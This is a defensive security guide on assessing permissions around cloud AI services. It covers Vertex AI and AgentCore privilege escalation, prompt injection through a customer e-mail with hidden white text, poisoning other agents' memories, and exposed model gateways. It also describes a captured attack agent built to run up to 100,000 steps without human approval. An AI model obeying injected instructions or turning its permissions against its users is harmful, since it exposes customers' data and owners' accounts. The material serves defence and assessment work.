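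The second fault began with a poisoned model, which a victim might download from a public repository and deploy without knowing that it contained hostile code. In Unit 42's test, the code ran under an account with read-only permissions, which were enough to download every other model deployed in the project. The code could also download adapters, the files of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's console had greyed out the export button for these models, so their owners could reasonably have thought nobody could copy them.

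Google fixed both faults, as SC Media also reported. Unit 42 doesn't say whether Google reduced the service agent's permissions or only closed the route to them.

Fourteen months later, XM Cyber's researchers reached the Custom Code Service Agent by another route, through Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads a computation over a cluster of machines. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports that a user with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link labelled "Head node interactive shell". The link opened a command line with root access on the machine that directs the cluster, where the user could fetch the service agent's token, a temporary credential. The token's scope blocked IAM operations, so the user couldn't use it to take on further identities, but it allowed reading and writing in storage and BigQuery.

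Their other route went through Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents, and required the permission aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update, which lets a user replace an agent's code. The researchers hid malicious code in a currency-conversion tool. When someone asked the agent to use the tool, the code ran and fetched the token of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. With this token, an attacker could read every chat session in the project, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's storage. The attacker didn't need permission to upload to the victim's storage, because Agent Engine accepted code from a public container in any account.

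The Ray finding is more serious because administrators would not expect a Viewer to be able to overwrite data. They should expect that anyone they allow to update an agent can run code, though perhaps not that this person can read every stored file.

Google told the researchers that both services were working as intended, but passed the report to its product team to consider a fix. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, called the problem a high-severity vulnerability. They disagree partly about what a permission should include. Google Cloud's documentation now states that permission to create a reasoning engine "implies read access" to the project's stored objects, but an administrator can't guess this from the permission's name.

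Google has since added a safer option called agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity with a small set of starting permissions. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that it was generally available for Agent Runtime, the new name for Agent Engine. However, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, an agent still runs as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the customer chooses otherwise. That role still includes permission to read stored files, and its current permissions also include deleting model endpoints and fetching read tokens for linked code repositories.

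Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that, with agent identity, Google rejects an agent's token if someone uses it outside the agent's environment. Hostile code inside the agent could still act as that agent, but it would get only that agent's permissions instead of those of a shared account. Developers can turn off the protection against stolen tokens with an environment variable, so an assessor should check whether they have.

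No fix for Ray is on record. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* cover neither of XM Cyber's routes, which is consistent with Google's position that there was no vulnerability. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that a person needs at least the platform's User role, which is separate from Viewer, to reach a cluster's public endpoint. But that sentence is about connections from Ray's own client program, and XM Cyber went through the console. An assessor can check whether the Viewer role still gives access that way by trying the console link from a test account that has only that role.

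Google Cloud customers can replace the default service account for all the machines in a Ray cluster with a custom one. If that account can read only the cluster's training data, an intruder has little to steal. Shparaga and Hasson also advise restricting aiplatform.persistentResources permissions to people who need access to the machines. This means replacing the Viewer role with a custom role that omits those permissions.

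### Repairing a data scientist's role

Suppose the furniture shop employs a data scientist who trains a model to predict which orders customers will return. The data scientist's role has this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "UseSageMaker",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "sagemaker:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "PassRoles",
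      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The condition in PassRoles restricts which service can receive a role, but not which role the data scientist can pass. The finance team has a role called PayrollForecast, which SageMaker can take on and which can read staff salaries. Although the policy doesn't mention salaries, the data scientist, or anyone who steals their credentials, can create a notebook with PayrollForecast, open it and read them.

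Restricting iam:PassRole wouldn't be enough. If finance already has a notebook with that role, "sagemaker:*" lets the data scientist generate a link to the notebook and open it without passing any role.

Before narrowing the policy, the assessor asks the data scientist what the work involves and checks the answer against CloudTrail. Both show that the data scientist starts training jobs, checks on them and sometimes stops them, always with a role called ReturnsTraining. A narrower policy allows just that:

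```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "TrainReturnsModel",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob",
        "sagemaker:DescribeTrainingJob",
        "sagemaker:StopTrainingJob"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:sagemaker:us-east-1:111122223333:training-job/returns-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "PassReturnsRole",
      "Effect": "Allow",
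      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ReturnsTraining",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The number 111122223333 stands for the shop's account. The data scientist can now manage only jobs whose names begin with "returns-", and can pass only one role, ReturnsTraining. The assessor has to review that role too, because the data scientist writes the code that runs with it and can therefore use all its permissions. The role should allow little beyond reading the order history, saving finished models and writing logs.

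The assessor then asks the data scientist to run a small training job from start to finish under the new policy. The job works, but the console's list of jobs fails to load because the policy lacks sagemaker:ListTrainingJobs. AWS can't limit this action to particular jobs, so the assessor adds it in a separate statement with "*" as the resource. This lets the data scientist see the names of other teams' jobs, which the shop accepts.

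The assessor also has to confirm that the old routes are closed. The data scientist tries to start a job called returns-test with the PayrollForecast role, and then to open the finance team's notebook. AWS should refuse both. The assessor checks the error messages, because a mistyped role name would also make the first attempt fail. The first message should name iam:PassRole, and the second sagemaker:CreatePresignedNotebookInstanceUrl. Finally, a job running with the ReturnsTraining role tries to open a dummy file that the finance team has placed beside the salaries.

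A small test job may not perform every action that the full monthly retraining does, so the assessor stays available for the next run. If that run fails because a permission is missing, the assessor can add that permission without restoring "sagemaker:*".

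## Checking what deployed agents are allowed to do

A deployed agent needs its own review, even if every employee's role already has narrow permissions. The shop's data scientist decides how to use the permissions in a role, but an agent's decisions depend partly on text that strangers write and on tools that other developers may have built. Anyone who can steer the agent through that text or those tools can use its permissions.

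### How an outsider steers an agent

Suppose the furniture shop deploys a returns agent on AgentCore. The agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. One customer writes about a broken chair and adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the last 20 orders and put the buyers' addresses in the reply.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and other text, such as a customer's e-mail, in one stream and has no dependable way to tell which parts are commands. An attacker can type the instructions into a chat window or leave them in a document or web page that an agent later reads.

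The damage the e-mail can do depends on the agent's tools. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, the e-mail may expose other customers' addresses. Even if the agent's role can read payroll files, the e-mail can't expose them unless the agent has a tool that opens files. A tool that runs code removes this limit, because code on the agent's machine can usually fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service and then use every permission the role has.

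A malicious tool can do the same without any prompt injection. Developers install tools, and sometimes whole agents, that strangers have shared online, so they can install a malicious one just as they might install a malicious software package.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. Content filters may catch some attempts, but Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* points out that they do not limit an agent's permissions. An assessor should therefore assume that an attacker controls the agent and work out what its permissions would allow.

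### What a hostile agent could read on Google Cloud

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a test of this kind on Vertex AI. The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service, and deployed it on Agent Engine. Any call to the agent then returned a token for the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the shared identity that XM Cyber's researchers had gained access to by replacing an agent's code. Because Unit 42 wrote and deployed the malicious tool itself, the test shows what an attacker gains by controlling an agent, but not how easily an outsider could take one over.

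The token could read every file stored in the customer's project, as XM Cyber had found. Google Cloud's published permissions for the service agent also include creating, updating and deleting agents' memories, so a hostile agent with this identity could change the memories of other agents in the project.

The token also worked in projects that belong to Google. The researchers used it to download private container images (packaged copies of a program and its files), including those for the software at the core of Agent Engine. They could also list other private images they hadn't known existed. Ordinary user accounts couldn't open the repositories that held these images. The researchers also found deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent, and these files named some of Google's internal storage buckets.

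The researchers tried to open one of those internal buckets, but Google's systems denied them access. Google told them that the service agent cannot alter production images, so an attacker couldn't use it to plant code in other customers' agents. The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with, covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. But reading anyone's mail would also have required an IAM permission that Google doesn't grant by default.

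Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to supply their own service account instead of the default one. This helps only if the new account has fewer permissions. Google Cloud says a custom account will probably need the Agent Platform User role, and that agents can share service accounts. If the shop gave all its agents the same custom account, each agent would have every permission that any of them needed. A separate account for each agent avoids this, as does Google's newer agent identity, which by default limits an agent to its own sessions, memories and sandboxes.

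### How one AgentCore agent could reach the others

Unit 42 found a similar problem on AWS and named it Agent God Mode. It came from the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that packages an agent and sets up a runtime to host it, a memory store, a repository for its container image and a role. If the developer didn't name an existing role, the toolkit created one with permissions that covered other agents' resources throughout the account as well as the agent's own.

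| What the role allowed | What an attacker in control of one agent could do | A narrower setting |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading images from any repository | Read other programs' code and any secrets stored with it | The agent's own repository |
| Reading and writing any memory | Copy or falsify what other agents remember | The agent's own memory |
| Using any code interpreter | Run code with that interpreter's role | The agent's own interpreter, or none |
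| Invoking any runtime | Send instructions to a more powerful agent | Only the agents it has to call |

An attacker can combine these permissions. Suppose the shop has also used the toolkit for a second agent, which helps staff with purchasing and remembers the prices that suppliers have agreed to. An attacker who controls the returns agent wants those prices but doesn't know the ID of the purchasing agent's memory. They use the returns agent's role to log in to the image registry and download the purchasing agent's image. A configuration file in the image contains the memory ID, and the role then lets them read the memory. They could also add a false entry, such as a claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the purchasing agent might rely on it weeks later.

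Keeping the ID out of the image would make this attack harder. But the ID is only an address, so anyone who found it in a log could use it the same way, as long as their role covered every memory in the account.

In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the attack with a hostile agent and a victim agent. All four permissions in the table worked as Unit 42 had described. The attack took less than a minute, and a single request returned the victim's conversation history, including API credentials and customer-support messages. Torkura also planted an instruction in the victim's memory, and AgentCore turned it into a long-term record that outlasted the session.

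By default, CloudTrail recorded neither the reading of the memory nor the planted instruction. With additional logging on, it showed that one agent had written to another's memory, but replaced the text with a notice saying the text was hidden for security reasons. An investigator would know that someone had tampered with the memory, but would have to read the memory to find out what was written.

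Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It also added a warning to its documentation that the generated roles are for development and testing.

### Code interpreters with stronger roles

An agent may need to run code to add up a spreadsheet or draw a chart. AgentCore's ready-made code interpreter has no AWS credentials, but customers can create custom interpreters and give them roles, for example to let the code fetch files from S3. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* showed that this can lead to privilege escalation, because whoever submits code to an interpreter can use its role.

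Suppose the purchasing agent has an interpreter whose role can read supplier contracts. The returns agent's role can't read the contracts, but it can use any interpreter in the account. The returns agent can therefore read them by sending code to the purchasing agent's interpreter. An assessor who checked only which roles can read the contracts would miss this, so whenever an agent can use an interpreter, the assessor also has to check what that interpreter's role allows.

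An employee or an ordinary program, as well as an agent, can call the interpreter directly with two permissions, `bedrock-agentcore:StartCodeInterpreterSession` and `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter`. Someone who can create an interpreter and pass it a role can also choose which role to use, much as the data scientist could with a SageMaker notebook.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* confirms that any code running inside the interpreter's machine can fetch the role's credentials, whatever the network setting. Unit 42 found a way around the interpreter's network isolation, so isolation is not a reliable substitute for a role with narrow permissions.

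AWS advises giving an interpreter or agent no more permissions than the people and programs that can call it have. This is usually practical for an interpreter but harder for the returns agent, whose purpose is to look up orders for customers who have no AWS permissions. The tools of such an agent have to check what each customer may see.

Sonrai wanted each interpreter to have a policy listing who could call it, but AgentCore didn't support such policies at the time. AWS has since added them for runtimes and gateways, and Jinno (2026), in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, noticed in March that memory supports them too. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* doesn't list code interpreters as a supported resource. Sonrai's alternative still works. A service control policy can deny the use of a particular interpreter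 to everyone except one role. Only the organisation's administrators can set such a policy, so a developer who creates an interpreter has to ask them for it.

### Whether broad defaults are flaws

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's generated roles "should never be used in a production system", which implies that a customer who leaves one in production is at fault. Unit 42 blames the default, and in *Double Agents* it calls giving agents broad permissions by default "a dangerous security flaw by design".

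AWS has a reasonable case. IAM enforced the role's policy as written, and the role belonged to the customer, who could edit it or supply another. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to the toolkit, shows how to limit a production role to one image repository. An attacker also has to control one agent before using it against the others. Neither Unit 42 nor Torkura reports a real victim or counts how many production agents have the role, and both work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

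The case is weaker given how people use the toolkit. The guide advertises automatic role creation under the heading "Instant Setup", and AWS's *A starter toolkit for using Bedrock AgentCore* promises "enterprise-grade security and reliability" from the AgentCore services. AWS added its warning only after Unit 42's report. The toolkit's role, like the one from SageMaker's Quick Setup, can stay in use when a trial becomes a live service.

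There was also little reason for the toolkit to create such a broad role. It created the repository, the memory and the role during the same setup, so it could have named that exact repository and memory in the role's policy. An agent under development doesn't normally need to read other agents' memories.

AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample role for agents that run from container images, but the role doesn't fully follow AWS's own advice. In December 2026 it still allowed downloads from every repository in the account, although it left out the permissions to use other agents' memories, interpreters and runtimes. A customer who copied it would block most of Torkura's attack but still expose the code of every program in the registry.

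AWS is right that Agent God Mode isn't a software vulnerability in the usual sense, but the default permissions were broader than they needed to be, and a warning in the documentation doesn't narrow the roles customers already have. Google's defaults are harder to defend. Customers didn't write the service agent's permissions and couldn't narrow its token's scopes, and only Google could stop the service agent from opening Google's private images.

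A toolkit role in production is a fault by AWS's own standard, so an assessor doesn't have to settle the dispute. These roles are easy to find because the toolkit gives them names that begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`. Somebody may have copied the policy into a role with another name, so the assessor should also search for AgentCore permissions that cover every memory, interpreter or runtime. AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI for new projects, but it warns that the CLI's generated policies are also unsuitable for production.

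The same role matters less in a development account that holds only invented data. If developers have copied real customer records into the account, the assessor should treat it like a production account.

### Reviewing one agent

The shop asks an assessor to review the returns agent. The developer supplies the agent's code, a list of its tools and the name of its role, and the assessor checks each against the account.

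#### Identity

The returns agent has a role that the toolkit created. The assessor replaces it with a custom role called ReturnsAgent, which lets the agent use one model, download its own image, use its own memory and write logs. The only remaining wildcard is on `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken`, because AWS can't limit that action to a single repository.

The role's trust policy should let AgentCore assume the role only for this agent's runtime in the shop's account. AWS also recommends a permissions boundary, which caps what a role can do. If a developer later adds "s3:*" while fixing an error, the boundary can still keep the agent out of the payroll files.

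An agent on the older Bedrock Agents service can have several roles, and the assessor has to check each one. Sonrai Security also tells customers to check the policy on each Lambda function behind a tool.

On Google Cloud, the `effectiveIdentity` field shows which identity an agent runs as. An agent with its own identity may still have broad access, because an administrator can grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once. The assessor should look for these group grants as well as grants to the individual agent.

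Deny policies need the same careful reading. One Google Cloud sample is meant, according to its comment, to stop agents from creating or deleting storage buckets. The permissions it denies are for deleting buckets and creating IAM roles, so a customer who copied it would still let agents create buckets.

#### Tools

For each tool, the assessor writes down what it can read or change, which inputs it accepts, and where it checks them. The returns agent's instructions forbid refunds over $200, but the refund tool accepts any amount. A hostile e-mail might cause the model to issue a larger refund, so the shop moves the limit into the tool's code.

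The order lookup has a similar fault, since it accepts the customer number that the model supplies. The shop changes it to take the customer's identity from the website login, which the model can't alter. A sender's e-mail address is easy to fake, so customers who request returns by e-mail get a link to log in before the agent looks up an order.

If an agent calls its tools through an AgentCore gateway, a gateway policy can also enforce such limits. AWS lets these policies control who may call a tool and with which inputs. Any tool that fetches web addresses needs a rule that blocks internal addresses, including the metadata service's.

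The assessor tests the tools directly by requesting a $500 refund and another customer's order, both of which the tools should reject every time. A hostile e-mail is a useful additional test, but a model that ignores one may still follow another that is worded differently.

#### Memory

The assessor checks what data the agent stores, for how long, and who can read or change it. The returns agent has been storing full e-mails, including home addresses, when it needs only the order number and the outcome. The shop shortens the records and deletes the old ones.

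A policy on the memory can keep other agents out, but it has to forbid them explicitly. According to AWS's table of policy combinations, access through the caller's own role is enough if the memory's policy doesn't mention that caller. A policy that merely allowed ReturnsAgent would therefore leave the purchasing agent's broad toolkit role as powerful as before. This one denies access to everyone else:

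```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyReturnsAgent",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
        "bedrock-agentcore:GetEvent",
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
        "bedrock-agentcore:DeleteEvent",
        "bedrock-agentcore:ListMemoryRecords",
        "bedrock-agentcore:GetMemoryRecord",
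        "bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords",
        "bedrock-agentcore:BatchCreateMemoryRecords",
        "bedrock-agentcore:BatchUpdateMemoryRecords",
        "bedrock-agentcore:DeleteMemoryRecord",
        "bedrock-agentcore:BatchDeleteMemoryRecords"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/returns_mem-EXAMPLE",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotEquals": {
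          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ReturnsAgent"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

"Principal" specifies which callers the statement covers, here all of them, and the condition exempts ReturnsAgent. Since the policy only denies access, ReturnsAgent still needs permission in its own policy to use the memory. The policy can't stop a hijacked returns agent from writing false entries to its own memory, so important facts such as a refund's status should come from the order database.

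#### Code interpreter

The returns agent uses a custom interpreter to calculate partial refunds, a task that doesn't require access to AWS. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends creating interpreters without a role in such cases, because the machine then has no credentials to steal. The shop replaces the interpreter with one that has no role.

If an interpreter does need a role, the assessor lists everyone who can submit code to it and compares their permissions with the role's. CloudTrail doesn't record these submissions by default. AWS charges for the extra logging, which records who called the interpreter but not the code they sent, so the code has to be logged separately.

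#### Network

The assessor notes which addresses the agent can reach and which networks can reach it. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a check that fails any runtime in public network mode. AWS recommends a private network, where the customer can allow outgoing connections only to the services the agent needs.

Google Cloud's equivalent, VPC Service Controls, blocks an agent from the public internet altogether. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* warns that these controls don't work with Agent Gateway, so a customer who relies on the gateway needs other restrictions.

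A private network can't stop data from leaving through a tool meant to send it out. The returns agent has to e-mail customers, and an attacker could try to make it send out other people's order details. The shop therefore lets the e-mail tool write only to the address on the customer's account.

#### Who may invoke the agent

On AgentCore, the permission to send an agent a prompt is `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime`. BeyondTrust found that a similarly named permission, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, lets a caller run commands with administrator rights on the agent's machine, without involving the model or its guardrails, and so obtain the credentials of the agent's role. The ready-made policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess includes this second permission, so the assessor removes the policy from the website's role and leaves only permission to invoke the returns agent.

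AgentCore runs each session on a separate virtual machine, but it doesn't check that a session belongs to the customer who asks for it. The website has to do that. To test this, the assessor logs in as one test customer and tries to continue another's session. The assessor also checks that customers can't choose the user ID that the website passes to the agent, since AgentCore can accept this ID without verifying it.

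If the shop puts a gateway in front of the agent to apply guardrails and policies, the runtime must accept calls only from the gateway. Otherwise, anyone with permission to invoke the runtime directly can bypass all the guardrails and policies.

#### Testing the new limits

The assessor finishes by running a small test program with the ReturnsAgent role. The program tries to download the purchasing agent's image, read its memory, use its interpreter and invoke it, and AWS should refuse all four attempts. The developer then processes a test return from the first message to the refund, to make sure the new limits haven't broken the returns agent.

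AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter. The shop should also review them whenever a developer adds a tool, because a new tool can let an attacker use permissions that the agent's role already had.

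## Finding model endpoints that anyone can reach

Narrow permissions help only if the endpoint checks who is calling. Many self-hosted model servers don't, so anyone who finds the address can use them, regardless of IAM policies. To find these servers, the assessor has to try to reach the organisation's endpoints from the internet without credentials.

### How an endpoint becomes public

Suppose a developer at the furniture shop wants to test whether a downloaded model can write product descriptions. They rent a machine with a graphics processor and install Ollama, which has no login of its own. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. To use it from a laptop, the developer changes the setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all the machine's network addresses. The cloud firewall still blocks the laptop, so the developer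 adds a rule that lets any address connect to port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama uses. The trial ends a week later, but the machine keeps running and the rule stays in place.

Software packaged in a container often listens on all addresses by default, so the developer may not even have to change the setting. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, blame tools that are designed for a trusted local machine and have login features that are turned off or poorly documented. *Active Campaign Detected*, Pillar Security's account of an operation that hijacked models and resold access to them, lists development and staging systems with public addresses as another source of exposure.

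A gateway to a company's paid accounts is often a more valuable find than a single server. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has a master key that serves as the administrator's password, and its setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 294 accepted that key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Of those 294, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything. Bifrost, another open-source gateway, ships with the login for its management interface turned off. The ordinary program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) explains that the official container image listens on all addresses.

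Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connect models to tools such as databases and file stores. Developers usually mean to run them locally or inside a trusted network, and the protocol's specification doesn't require a login, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out. If a developer moves a server to a public address without adding a login, strangers can list and use its tools.

Managed endpoints such as Bedrock's are safer because they require a signed request or a key, but the application in front of them can still let anyone use the model. The shop's chatbot signs a request for any visitor who types a question. A public chatbot has to do this, but an internal tool that does the same without requiring a login lets strangers use a model the company pays for. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Speed Defeats AI Security* reports that one scan found 518 open servers in front of commercial models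 such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

### What a stranger can do

| Endpoint | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted model server | Run prompts on the owner's machine; list, copy, delete or replace its models |
| Gateway, with an ordinary user's access | Run prompts on the owner's paid accounts |
| Gateway, with an administrator's access | Also read stored keys, prompts and answers, and use connected tools |
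| MCP server | List the tools and use them, for example to read files or query a database |
| Open application in front of a managed endpoint | Run prompts at the owner's expense and use any data and tools the application offers |

Ollama accepts prompts and commands for managing models at the same address. Hou and colleagues sent both to a sample of 384 Ollama servers without logging in. About 75% responded to a request to list their models, 57% to a request for text, 54% to a request to upload a model elsewhere and 28% to a request to delete one. The researchers sent only non-destructive requests, so a response to the deletion command doesn't prove that a deletion would have succeeded.

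The upload command matters most to an organisation that has trained its own model, because a thief can use it to send the model to another server. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found privately adapted models on the open servers. Replacing a model is harder to notice than stealing one. If a stranger deletes the shop's model and installs an altered one under the same name, the shop's programs will keep requesting the model by that name and relying on its answers. If an agent uses the model, those answers can include instructions to run a tool.

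An administrator of a LiteLLM gateway can also get into the cloud account it runs in. LiteLLM lets administrators create routes that forward requests to any address, and Wiz used one to fetch the machine's credentials from the metadata service. The second version of that service didn't prevent this, because LiteLLM can forward the headers that version requires. Nobody has reported this attack against a real company. LiteLLM's maintainers trust administrators by design and have issued no fix, so a company has to protect itself by giving the gateway's machine a role with few permissions.

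Attackers steal prompts as well as computing power. In November 2026, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many model hosts, dropped three hosts after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts from those hosts for months (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

### Flaws in the gateways themselves

Strangers can still get through a gateway with a strong key if its software is out of date. In 2026, researchers published a series of flaws that make this possible.

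| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM with no master key set | A connection to the gateway | Administrator rights | 1.82.0-stable |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35030 | An optional login method that the owner had turned on | A way past the login | 1.83.0 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | A connection and any made-up token | The tools behind the gateway | 1.84.0 |
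| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-49468 | A connection and a falsified header | A way past the login | 1.84.0 |
| Bifrost, CVE-2026-90898 | A connection to the management interface with its login off | The ability to run commands on the server | 2.1.0 |

The made-up token worked because LiteLLM responded to a failed check by creating an empty user record, which carried no restrictions, instead of rejecting the caller. Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822* dates the disclosure to 30 June, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers tried the flaw on Wiz's decoy servers. Attackers also used another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to install cryptocurrency miners on the decoys. LiteLLM let users test the settings for a new MCP server, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of flaws that attackers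 are known to exploit.

For owners who can't immediately upgrade to fix the header flaw, Wiz's *CVE-2026-49468* suggests temporarily placing the gateway behind a proxy that checks the header.

Attackers can exploit some flaws only if they have a valid account. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how combining three such flaws could turn an ordinary user into an administrator who could run code on the server. According to LiteLLM (2026), exploiting two of the high-severity flaws fixed in version 1.83.0 also required a valid key. Such flaws matter most where a company has given keys to many people, since a thief needs only one key.

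Wiz emphasises that CVE-2026-59821 lets an attacker run code with full control of the gateway's container, but LiteLLM's maintainers rate the flaw as low severity because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account. That rating makes sense for a gateway with a secret master key, but not for one that accepts "sk-1234", because anyone on the internet can use that key to get the same privileges.

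An assessor should record each gateway's version and compare it with the project's latest advisories. A newer version can still be vulnerable. Bifrost 2.0.0, for example, fixed an earlier flaw but not CVE-2026-90898. LiteLLM 1.84.0 is not a permanent upgrade target either, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported further flaws in October. Owners may have little time to upgrade. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* recorded attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure.

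### How many endpoints are open

Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only about 2% were behind an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the caller log in before the server returns anything. A server without this gate may still block strangers, for example by showing a login page or requiring a key with each prompt, so strangers could use at most about 98% of the endpoints.

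In April 2025, Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 320,102 services running 15 AI tools. They sent requests without a login to a random sample of services for each of 13 tools. About 80% of the sampled Ollama servers responded, compared with fewer than 3% of those running vLLM and about 0.5% of those running Open WebUI, a chat interface. If the samples are representative, about 133,000 of the services, or 42%, would have answered requests without a login, including about 125,000 Ollama servers.

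Even that estimate includes duplicates. The researchers found 6,206 of their "instances" under one domain name on two IP addresses. They attribute this to automated hosting, but a decoy that imitates many products would look much the same.

A long scan can also count the same server several times, because a cloud machine often gets a new address when its owner stops and restarts it. SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 Ollama servers over roughly 300 days, but MEXC's *23,000 active hosts, 130 countries* (2026) reports 23,000 active hosts.

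Counts of exposed endpoints can be unreliable because many are decoys, or honeypots, which researchers set up to attract and record attackers. When Wiz repeated its search for LiteLLM gateways in August 2026, it found more than 85,000, compared with 3,074 in February. Wiz concluded that most were decoys or test systems and that the two numbers should not be compared. Operators also expose some real gateways on purpose. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes more than 10,000 that are run as relays to hide where requests come from.

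Counts of exposed servers can rise because scanning improves. The same search on Shodan, another search engine for connected devices, found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack attributes part of the rise, but not all of it, to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

Changes in what researchers count can also look like a trend. Intruder, a vulnerability scanning company, sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. Cisco had reported 18% in September 2025, so Intruder concluded that the problem was growing. But Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) explains that most of the servers in Cisco's scan had no model loaded. Intruder had left such servers out, which would raise its percentage even if nothing had changed.

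Estimates for MCP servers vary just as widely. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports that Censys found the 12,520 servers at 8,758 addresses, with no credentials needed to connect. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI counted 1,467, of which 70 offered a tool for running database queries. Those 70 are more worrying than the total, since an exposed server that can only report the weather does little harm.

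Like the surveys of customer accounts, these scans mainly help an assessor decide where to look first, because they count only servers visible from the public internet. Most of the servers that respond without a login run Ollama, and many are on rented machines. Of the 12,000 servers LeakIX found, 1,686 were on AWS.

### What visitors to decoy servers wanted

Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most visitors were looking for model endpoints, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*.

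In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy their complete instructions, apparently believing it was a real model. Their program sends a hijacked model a goal and a description of about 74 tools, then carries out the model's chosen actions against other victims. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including scanning for targets and stealing databases and passwords.

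The owner of the hijacked model pays for this planning. If the attacker reaches the model through a gateway to the owner's paid account, the provider will also see the attack under the owner's name and may suspend the account.

Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy didn't run the attacker's tools. The capture therefore shows how the operators meant the agent to work, but not whether it ever broke into anything. Symantec found that none of the individual techniques were new. The case does not seem to be isolated, because Zenity's decoys also recorded attackers using hijacked endpoints to run agents against live targets.

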